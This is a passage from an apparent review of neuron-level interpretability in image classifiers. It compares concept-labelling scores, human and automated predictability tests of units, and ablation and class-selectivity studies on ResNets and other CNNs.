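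Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose concepts were already known, mostly units in a network's output layer. They measured how well each score ranked the correct labels above the wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84 and IoU at 0.81. Precision reached only 0.67. Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations instead of dividing them into active and inactive. IoU might have done worse with Network Dissection's fixed 0.5% activation threshold, because Oikarinen and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on a small sample of units.

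### Labels without outlines

Several newer methods don't need images in which someone has outlined each concept. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, uses CLIP to estimate how well each word on a list matches each image. It then looks for the word that best fits the images activating a unit. Its score is a version of weighted pointwise mutual information, which Oikarinen and colleagues write as

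Σ [log c(x) − λ log m]

The sum covers the images x that activate the unit, c(x) is the estimated probability that image x shows the concept, and m is the average of c(x) over all images. The second term penalises concepts that are common across all images, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.8 in a unit's active images and 0.05 on average, while "animal" has 0.9 and 0.2. With λ = 1, each active image adds 2.8 to the score for "dog" and 1.5 to the score for "animal", so "dog" wins. With λ = 0, "animal" wins. The choice of λ also affected the tests with spoiled labels, which the score passed with some settings and failed with others, so Oikarinen and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

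INVERT, another method from 2023, still uses labelled images, but each label applies to the whole image. Its score is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, with ties counted as half. This score fails the test with missing labels, because it falls for only 53% of real units. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show pets, a unit is active on exactly those 100, and 50 of them show dogs. The score is 1 for "pet" and still over 0.999 for "dog", while the IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. The score is therefore good at showing that a unit prefers a concept, but it can easily miss that a label is too narrow.

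MILAN, introduced by Hernandez and colleagues in 2022, writes a free description instead of choosing from a list. It collects the image regions that activate a unit most, E, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term rewards descriptions that fit the regions, and the second penalises phrases that people would use for almost any unit. Neural networks trained on human descriptions estimate both probabilities. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, MILAN described a layer2 unit as "edges of objects", a layer3 unit as "birds" and a layer4 unit as "items with straight features". Broden has no category for edges, so Network Dissection couldn't have produced the first label.

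This freedom seems to make the labels less stable. When Srivastava and colleagues added noise of 0.02 to the images, 29% of MILAN's descriptions in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 changed, compared with 6% of the Network Dissection labels. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because two descriptions can differ in wording but not in meaning. To decide which descriptions had changed, the researchers used a measure of text similarity and chose the cut-off by reading 500 pairs.

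It is also harder to say when a free description is correct. The MILAN paper compares the system's descriptions with ones that people wrote after seeing each unit's top images. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this assumes each unit has one correct description, which is doubtful for a polysemantic unit or one that responds to a pattern with no name. The human descriptions are also based only on top images, so they can miss the same things as the descriptions they are meant to check.

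### Checking a label on new images

A more direct test is to collect new images of the labelled concept and see whether they activate the unit. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, did this for the 64 units of a fully connected layer in InceptionV3, a later version of GoogLeNet. They had trained the network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. Their method has four steps:

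1. For each unit, put images that reach at least 80% of its highest activation in a positive group, and images that stay at or below 20% in a negative group.
2. Search a hierarchy of concepts based on Wikipedia for a description that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. The score, called coverage, is the share of images in both groups that the description sorts correctly.
3. Download up to 100 images of the concept from Google and check whether at least 80% of a first batch activate the unit.
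4. Use a second batch to test statistically whether the unit responds more to these images than to images of other units' concepts.

Coverage is a form of accuracy, so it has the same weakness with unequal groups. If a unit has 20 positive and 180 negative images, a concept that appears in none of them gets a coverage of 90%. The new images are therefore the more convincing part of the study. Of the 64 units, 32 passed the third step, and 29 of these also passed the fourth. The other three were labeled "cars", "plant" and "field".

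A unit can pass both steps and still produce many false alarms. The third step only measures how many images of the concept the unit misses, and the fourth can detect a difference that is consistent but small. The "crosswalk" unit separated the two groups clearly, with a median activation of 3.20 for crosswalks and 0 for other images. For the "fence" unit, the medians were 3.07 and 1.61, so it was also active on many other images.

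An earlier study using the same procedure confirmed 19 units in ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50. Sen Sarma and colleagues see the two results as evidence that the method works for different networks and datasets. But both the network and the images changed between the studies, so the difference between 19 and 32 units doesn't show that one architecture is easier to label. Testing residual-stream units in the same way would usefully supplement their IoU scores.

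### Synthetic images

A researcher can also look at images optimised to activate a unit as strongly as possible. This method doesn't require choosing a probe dataset, but people often can't interpret the images, and a unit with a clear image may not be selective.

Gale and colleagues tested this with AlexNet. They generated 100 synthetic images per unit, using a method designed to keep them realistic, and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was.

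| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | How often the name matched the class of the unit's top photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only units that most volunteers found interpretable. In the output layer, where each unit stands for a known class, the synthetic images were usually a good guide. In the hidden layers, people could interpret the images for only a few units, and the names usually didn't match the top photograph.

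Hidden-layer units not counted in these percentages may still be meaningful, because volunteers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, and many units in AlexNet detect these features. A mismatch with the top photograph is also weak evidence against an interpretation, since that photograph may be unusual or its class may not name the part that activates the unit.

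An optimised image shows a pattern that can activate a unit strongly, but photographs may never contain that pattern, so the unit's usual responses could have a different cause. This may be one reason why only 23 of the scale-invariant channels that Longon identified in ResNet-18 with synthetic images also passed the tests with photographs.

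## Whether people can predict a unit's response

People can understand what a unit responds to without having a name for it. After seeing enough images that activate the unit, they may be able to tell which new images will activate it. Borowski and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2021. The test needs no list of concepts or labelled images, so a unit that responds to an unnamed pattern can still score well.

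### The two-choice task

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the test to compare nine networks. In each trial, a participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly, nine that activate it weakly, and two new photographs, the queries. The participant tries to pick the query that activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

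The queries come from the ImageNet training set, which has 1.28 million images. For each unit, the researchers set aside the 180 most strongly activating images as possible references and used the next 20 as queries. They did the same with the most weakly activating images. All the queries therefore come from the 200 most extreme images at either end.

In this test, a unit's activation for an image is the average of its activation map, whereas Network Dissection is applied to each position separately. Suppose a small lamp activates a layer4 unit at 10 in one of its 49 positions and at 0 elsewhere, while patterned wallpaper activates it at 1 everywhere. The wallpaper would rank higher in this test because its average is 1 and the lamp's is about 0.2, but Network Dissection would be more likely to mark the lamp.

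Zimmermann and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units. They analysed the 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks, which excluded people who answered too quickly or failed obvious test questions. Thirty people judged each unit.

### Small differences between networks

Four of the nine networks are ResNets:

- a standard ResNet-50
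- a Wide ResNet-50, which has more channels inside its blocks
- a ResNet-50 trained adversarially
- a CLIP ResNet-50, trained on 400 million images with captions

The others are GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt and two vision transformers, one of them trained with CLIP.

With photographs as references, people answered about 80% of the trials correctly for every network. For the standard ResNet-50, they answered 83% correctly, according to Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They could have reached that score by understanding 66% of its units perfectly and guessing for the rest, so it doesn't mean that they understood 83% of the units.

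Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they found none that mattered by that standard. No network did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did somewhat worse. Neither a larger network nor more training data made units easier to predict.

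Synthetic reference images helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tried them. The study shows these scores only in a chart. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did significantly better with synthetic images than the standard one, and better than every other network except GoogLeNet. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

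People's scores varied much more between individual units than between networks, but it's unclear why. Zimmermann and colleagues expected people to do better if a unit's activation was concentrated in one part of the image, or if the unit was rarely active. Neither property reliably predicted the scores.

### Answering by elimination

People may get the right answer without understanding what activates a unit. For example, if all the weak references show corn and one query also shows corn, the other query is probably the right answer.

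Colin and colleagues tested this by replacing the strong references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal little about what the unit responds to. If people relied only on the strong references, their accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But the transformer's score is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50's is 23 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses relative to these baselines.

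However, subtracting the baseline puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because its higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points and the transformer 26 of a possible 46, which is about 57% in both cases. The similar shares support the conclusion that the networks hardly differ, but they also mean a score of 83% overstates how well people understand what activates ResNet-50's units.

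Colin and colleagues propose two other tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating options. Participants either click where they expect a feature to be active in a new image or describe the feature in their own words. The researchers have so far used these tasks on six vision transformers and no ResNets.

### Less extreme images

Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a harder version of the task with units from the standard ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50. They kept the same references but took the strong queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations, and made the weak queries less extreme too.

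Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and it fell further as the queries became less extreme. It dropped close to chance with synthetic references. Units with high scores in the easy task didn't necessarily keep them in the harder ones. Because of a mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were used at every difficulty level, but those 63 showed the same rapid decline.

The first step is a large change in rank, although the researchers describe it as only a slight increase in difficulty. The original queries ranked between 181st and 200th, while an image at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations ranks around 12,800th among the training images.

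The harder task can also penalise a very selective unit. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so if a unit responds only to monarch butterflies, the strong query, taken from the 99th percentile, would show something else. People who understood the unit perfectly might still have to guess. A unit that responds to dogs in general would be less affected, since many of the classes are dog breeds.

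Zimmermann and colleagues considered the related objection that the strongest activations might form a separate group with a different cause. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. But a smooth distribution doesn't guarantee that strong and moderate activations have the same cause. In ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues found units whose best descriptions changed with activation strength. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that a unit's top images are a poor guide to its weaker responses, though those responses may still follow a pattern.

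### Depth and predictability

If units became easier to understand with depth, people should score higher on units in later layers. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the scores within each layer and correlated these averages with layer depth. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores always rise with depth, and 0 would mean no consistent trend.

| Network | Correlation with depth | Significant? |
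|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | no |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.09 | no |
| Wide ResNet-50 | −0.16 | no |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39 | yes |
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | no |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | no |
| ConvNeXt | −0.09 | no |
| Vision transformer | 0.26 | no |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.64 | yes |

Only the two CLIP networks show a significant trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to predict and early layers harder. The training task could also explain the trend, because the CLIP networks learned to match images with captions, while the standard versions learned to classify images.

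The low correlations are weak evidence that depth has no effect. The researchers tested 84 units per network. In ResNet-50, these could have come from more than 100 layers, counting convolutions, normalisations and block outputs separately, so many layer averages must rest on a single unit. Each unit's score also has a standard error of about seven percentage points because it is based on only 30 answers. This much noise could hide a moderate trend.

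Even a flat trend would be compatible with the rise in object detectors that Zhou and colleagues found in later layers, because Network Dissection counts matches with a list of concepts, while the two-choice task measures how well examples help people predict a response. A unit in an early layer that responds to diagonal edges matches nothing in Broden, but people may recognise the pattern at once. People can also predict the response of a polysemantic unit in a late layer well if the references include all the things it responds to.

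The two methods also sample units differently. Network Dissection's ResNet units came from the end of the last stage, after the sum, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues included many units from inside the blocks. The number of unique detectors also tends to rise with a layer's width, but the average score per unit doesn't necessarily rise with it.

### Replacing people with image similarity

Testing every unit of a network with people would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a cost of about $25,000 for GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units alone. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a calculation, the machine interpretability score.

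The calculation relies on DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers tuned to match human judgements. For each trial, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average similarity between each query and the nine strong references, and between each query and the nine weak ones.
2. For each query, subtract the average for the weak references from the average for the strong ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the strong query and Δ₋ for the weak query.
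3. Convert the difference between the two results into a probability of answering correctly:

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises, and the researchers set it using 5% of the units that people had already judged. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The paper gives α as 0.16, but this is presumably a divisor. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 would keep every score below 0.66, and the reported averages are much higher. Suppose the strong query has similarities of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak query has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. Then Δ₊ is 0.2, Δ₋ is −0.1, and the difference is 0.3. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 1.9, which σ converts to a probability of 87%.

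The score correlated well with human scores, at 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units. Human scores based on 30 answers are noisy, so Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 for individual units.

They also tested whether the score could predict human results in advance. From the untested units of ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest machine scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.59. New participants did best on the first group, worst on the second, and in between on randomly chosen units. Their accuracy was close to the predictions. The result was the same for GoogLeNet.

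Close agreement with people also has a drawback, because the calculation uses the weak references too and can probably benefit from elimination as people do.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* offers a different automatic measure, clarity, which estimates how easy it is to see what a unit's example images have in common. Clarity is measured on those examples and doesn't require a prediction about new images.

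### What the automated score finds

Zimmermann and colleagues computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 networks, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about the same in every network, so the networks differed mainly in how many units were hard to predict and how low those units scored.

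More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. The human study had found no such relationship when it used photographs as references, but it covered only nine networks. However, a more accurate network can score nearly as high as a less accurate one. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation scored 0.901 with an accuracy of 81.2%, while GoogLeNet scored 0.908 with an accuracy of 69.2%.

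**Layer type.** Linear layers scored highest on average, followed by convolutions, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences were small but significant. In a standard ResNet, though, a convolution and the batch normalisation after it should score the same. Batch normalisation multiplies a trained channel by one constant and adds another, which either preserves the order of the images or reverses it. A reversal only swaps the strong and weak images, so p doesn't change. The advantage of convolutions over batch normalisation must therefore come largely from networks that arrange these layers differently.

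Scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network's depth, then rose steadily before dropping again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between score and depth was 0.85 when the researchers sorted the layers into 30 groups and averaged each group, but about 0.4 without grouping. Depth therefore has a clear average effect across hundreds of networks but is a poor predictor of any particular layer's score. An effect of this size could easily have gone unnoticed in the human study. The analysis groups layers by type and has no category for block outputs, so it provides little evidence about units in the residual stream.

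Wider convolutional and linear layers scored higher, which makes sense if wider layers need less superposition. But the correlation was only about 0.25 without grouping, and some of the effect may come from depth because later layers are often wider.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked a ResNet-50 over 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mostly because of later layers, and then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. If so, a unit's score can fall because the unit has learned a more complex feature, rather than because its responses have become arbitrary.

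The score can also be applied to directions. In a convolution inside a layer2 block of ResNet-50, the units averaged 0.854, while the features of a sparse autoencoder with ten times as many units reached up to 0.922. In a GoogLeNet layer where the units already averaged 0.912, autoencoders gave no strong benefit. This fits the rotation tests, where single units had no clear advantage over random directions inside residual blocks. Looking for better directions may help more inside these blocks than in layers where the units are already easy to predict.

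## Whether removing a labelled unit changes the output

A unit can have an accurate label and predictable responses even if the rest of the network hardly uses it. Ablation can test whether the network depends on a unit, and Longon used it on scale-invariant channels in ResNet-18. Most ablation studies, however, concern class-selective units, which respond more to one output class than to the others.

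### Selective for a class or for a concept

Gale and colleagues found class selectivity to be a poor sign of a reliable detector. The index is (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), where μ_max is a unit's mean activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. For a convolutional unit, researchers first average each activation map to one number. A unit that averages 6 for monarch butterflies and 2 for the other classes has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

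A unit can also match a concept well without being selective for a class. Suppose a unit in a Places365 network responds only to sky, with a mean activation of 4 in 180 outdoor classes and 0 in the other 185. Then μ_rest is about 1.97 and the selectivity is only 0.34. A unit that responds to an unnamed pattern found in a single class has a selectivity of 1 but matches no concept. Results about class selectivity therefore don't automatically apply to concept detectors.

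### Selective units and overall accuracy

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether networks depend more on selective units than on others. They used a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss increased on test images.

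Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. Its rank correlation with the damage from removing the unit was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

Selectivity rose with depth, while ablations did more damage in early layers. This difference between layers could by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage. But when Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer of the CIFAR-10 network separately, they still found a negative correlation in early layers. Later layers showed no relationship in either convolutional network.

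They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying such units could give a misleading picture of a network. But they noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for units selective for other features.

The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. In the CIFAR-10 network, setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that zero is a normal value after a ReLU and usually means that the unit hasn't detected its feature, while a constant average is like a weak detection in every image.

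### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that measuring overall accuracy misses most of what a single unit does. In an AlexNet trained on Places, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

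These results are compatible because overall accuracy averages over 365 classes. A drop of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. The largest reported drop, 50 points for waterfalls after a waterfall unit was removed, lowers it by less than 0.14 points.

For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit reduced accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class. Removing the five most important units for a class reduced its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten reduced it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

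Zhou and colleagues agreed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy. But removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the class it affected most. A unit's highest IoU with any concept was also related to this drop, though less strongly. They suggest that units aligned with a concept contribute to many classes, as a unit that detects sky would.

They also tried to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most. Predictions were right 38.7% of the time using the unit's concept scores and 38.1% using its class selectivity. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, so both scores contain useful information, but most of the predictions were wrong.

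The largest drop in accuracy for any one class can exaggerate a unit's importance, because random errors will affect some class the most. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, so a single additional mistake lowers that class's accuracy by two percentage points. Zhou and colleagues partly controlled for this by also removing random directions, in both AlexNet and the last stage of ResNet-18. Removing a unit usually lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did.

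Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. If two units have activations (3, 1), removing the first unit gives (0, 1), while removing the direction that weights both units equally gives (1, −1). Later layers never normally receive negative values after a ReLU, so the −1 could make removing a direction more harmful than it should be. Even so, the units still proved more important.

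*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19, a plain 19-layer network, harmed some classes more than others. Removing some filters even increased overall accuracy.

### The units that matter for one scene

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* examines larger groups of units in a VGG-16 network trained on Places365. For each scene class, Bau, Zhu and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on validation images without retraining it.

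The table shows the results for ski resorts. The middle column gives the balanced accuracy for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the accuracy for choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
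| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%. Results were similar across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units instead lowered balanced accuracy by only 3.6 points.

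The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Because the researchers chose these units by how much damage their removal caused, the labels are independent evidence that the network uses recognisable parts of the scene.

Units that were among the four most important for many classes also tended to have higher IoUs with their concepts. This helps explain why class selectivity and concept detection can give different results. A snow unit may be important for several wintry scenes because it detects snow well, but responding to all of them lowers its class selectivity.

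A stronger test of labels is to choose units by their labels and predict what removing them will do. The group did this in a generative network that produces pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%, while other objects stayed largely unchanged. The labels therefore predicted the effect, although a network that draws trees doesn't use its units in the same way as one that recognises trees.

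### How redundancy and skip connections hide a unit's role

A unit can matter even if removing it alone doesn't change the network's answer, so testing units one at a time can miss it. Suppose a network shown a bus image gives "bus" a score of 10 and "truck" a score of 6, and two bus units each contribute 3 to the bus score. Removing either unit leaves a bus score of 7, so the network still answers "bus". Removing both leaves 4, so the answer changes to "truck".

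This problem is likely in wide ResNets such as the ImageNet network described earlier, which had about 11 detectors per object.

A convolutional network can lose 70% of its channels without changing its answer. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) removed that many and measured the probability the network gave to the correct class for photographs of Birman cats. The probability was still 0.83 when channels were removed at random, but fell to 0.61 when the 70% started with the channels whose image reconstructions were most concentrated in one region.

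Skip connections add a second difficulty, because the result depends on where the researcher removes a unit. Suppose a channel has a value of 2 for dogs when it enters a block, and the block adds 1.5. Setting the block's contribution to zero before the sum leaves the 2, so the channel still detects dogs. Setting the channel to zero after the sum removes both parts, but a later block can add dog information to the same channel again. Earlier blocks may also have passed that information to other channels.

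A channel can be important even if removing it before the residual sum has little effect. If removing it after the sum has a large effect, the information may have come from an earlier block rather than the last one. Removing whole blocks has the same limitation, because information can still pass through the others. In the 54-block network studied by Veit and colleagues, removing ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ paths.

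### Training against selectivity

Ablating a unit can show whether a trained network uses it, but not whether the network had to learn it. The other layers adapted to the unit during training, and a network trained without it might have learned a different solution that works just as well.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training instead. They added a term for class selectivity to the loss:

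loss = classification loss − αS

S is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer, whose units have to be selective to identify the classes. Training reduces the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. With α = −1, for example, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

Their ResNet-18 learned to classify Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

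| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as at 0 |

A moderate reduction in selectivity improved the network, but lowering selectivity below about 0.10 made the network increasingly worse. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in both networks, to about 25% in ResNet-18 at α = 5.

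The penalty applied only to single units, so the networks might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks hadn't simply moved it from single units into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest possible selectivity hardly changed.

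This exception matters for concept detectors because most labelled ResNet units come from the end of the network. The penalty also acts on class selectivity, not on IoU. A network could lower it by replacing units that respond to single classes with units that respond to wheels or grass, which appear in many classes. The experiment shows that these networks can work without much of their class selectivity, but not whether they depend on units that match concepts.

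### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) measured the selectivity of ResNet-50's channels throughout 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four stages during the first epoch, mostly within the first few thousand batches. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three stages but stayed high in the fourth, layer4.

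| Stage | After the initial rise | Approximate final selectivity | More harmful to remove after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | falls | 0.2–0.3 | random channels |
| layer2 | falls | 0.2–0.3 | random channels |
| layer3 | falls | 0.4 | random channels |
| layer4 | stays high | 0.7 | the most selective channels |

For the last column, Ranadive and colleagues removed increasing numbers of channels from one stage at a time, starting with the most selective or in random order. The result for layer4 differs from the single-unit ablations of Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship in later layers between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it. Redundancy may explain the difference, because removing many selective channels together can eliminate information that survives when only one is missing.

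In layer1 and layer3, removing selective channels did more damage during the first epochs than later in training. The pattern was less clear in layer2. But in all three stages, removing random channels did more damage than removing selective ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues then used the selectivity penalty on the first three stages, with α = −20. The effect depended on when they applied it:

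- From the start and throughout training, the penalty clearly reduced accuracy, and the network never caught up.
- From epoch 5 onwards, accuracy was almost the same as without a penalty. Starting at any point from epoch 1 to epoch 4 gave similar results.
- From the start but only for the first four epochs, accuracy was lower at first but recovered by about epoch 20.

The researchers call early selectivity essential to successful training. The third result suggests a weaker conclusion, since the network can recover if it later trains for a period without the penalty. The strength of the penalty also matters, since suppressing selectivity from the start made little difference at α = −1. This is consistent with the good results Leavitt and Morcos obtained with mild penalties.

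The researchers suspect that selective units provide a crude shortcut at the start of training. The activations of early and late stages are very similar then, so late layers may be able to use class information from early layers almost directly, with skip connections carrying it forward. As training continues, the network learns better solutions, and the selective units in early stages remain but are no longer needed.

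This explanation fits the timing, but the experiments don't establish it. A strong penalty may also disrupt early training in other ways. Encouraging selectivity during the first epochs was harmful too, and both changes made the network predict some classes too often.

Suppressing selectivity from the start also reduced accuracy in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. But the early rise in selectivity appeared only in layer3 and layer4 of these smaller networks, so the pattern in ResNet-50's first two stages isn't common to all ResNets.

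### Claims that an experiment could refute

The disagreements about selective units partly come from vague claims about their importance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers should state in advance what result would prove them wrong. They illustrate this with four versions of a claim about feature-selective units:

1. These units are the foundation of how networks function. No experiment can test this because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
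2. If feature selectivity is important, such units should exist. This is testable, but finding them doesn't show that the network uses them.
3. If feature selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, removing such units should reduce accuracy.
4. Removing units selective for curves should reduce accuracy on images with curves, and more selective units should cause larger drops. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single units.

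A count of concept detectors supports only the second version, although the rotation tests improve on the count by providing a baseline. The bed and waterfall ablations come closer to supporting the fourth version because the damage was greatest in classes that fit the units' labels. But the fourth version requires comparing units with directions chosen to represent the same concept, and Zhou and colleagues compared them with random directions.

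A test of a dog unit in ResNet-50 could compare removing the unit with removing a learned dog direction. If removing the direction reduced accuracy on dog images much more, the unit would be only part of how the network represents dogs. If neither removal had much effect, other units might still contain the information, so the researcher would also have to remove groups of dog units.

### Causal tests since 2025

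Recent tests on ResNets often target groups of channels. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) looks for groups of channels that jointly influence ResNet-50's output. Removing 2% of channels, chosen from the two groups most closely related to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When the researchers kept only the selected channels, the network accurately classified only the target class.

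Choosing channels by their contribution to the output required fewer removals than choosing them by activation. The two rankings can differ because a unit's contribution also depends on its weight. For example, a last-layer unit with an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 would add 1 to the spider score, while a less active unit, with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, would add 6. Network Dissection uses only activations, so its labels don't show which unit contributes more.

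*NeurFlow* (2025) also tests groups of units, which it selects for their influence on units in the next layer. Keeping only these groups preserved much more of a network's accuracy than keeping random units.

Other experiments change the image instead of the network. *LINE* (2026) uses a generative model to remove a labelled concept from a photograph and then measures a ResNet-50 unit's response. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of unit 1564 to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for unit 549. This supports the labels but doesn't show whether the units affect the network's output. The edits can also leave the object in place or make other changes to the image.

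A label may also fail to describe how a unit responds when a concept is absent. *What is Missing?* (2026) found that 2,036 of 2,048 channels in a ResNet-50 layer also encode the absence of concepts, so a channel can become more active because something is missing from the image. This complicates ablation. If a unit is active unless a dog is present, setting it to zero gives later layers the same value that a dog would produce. The network might then make mistakes because of this false signal, even if the task doesn't require the information the unit usually carries.
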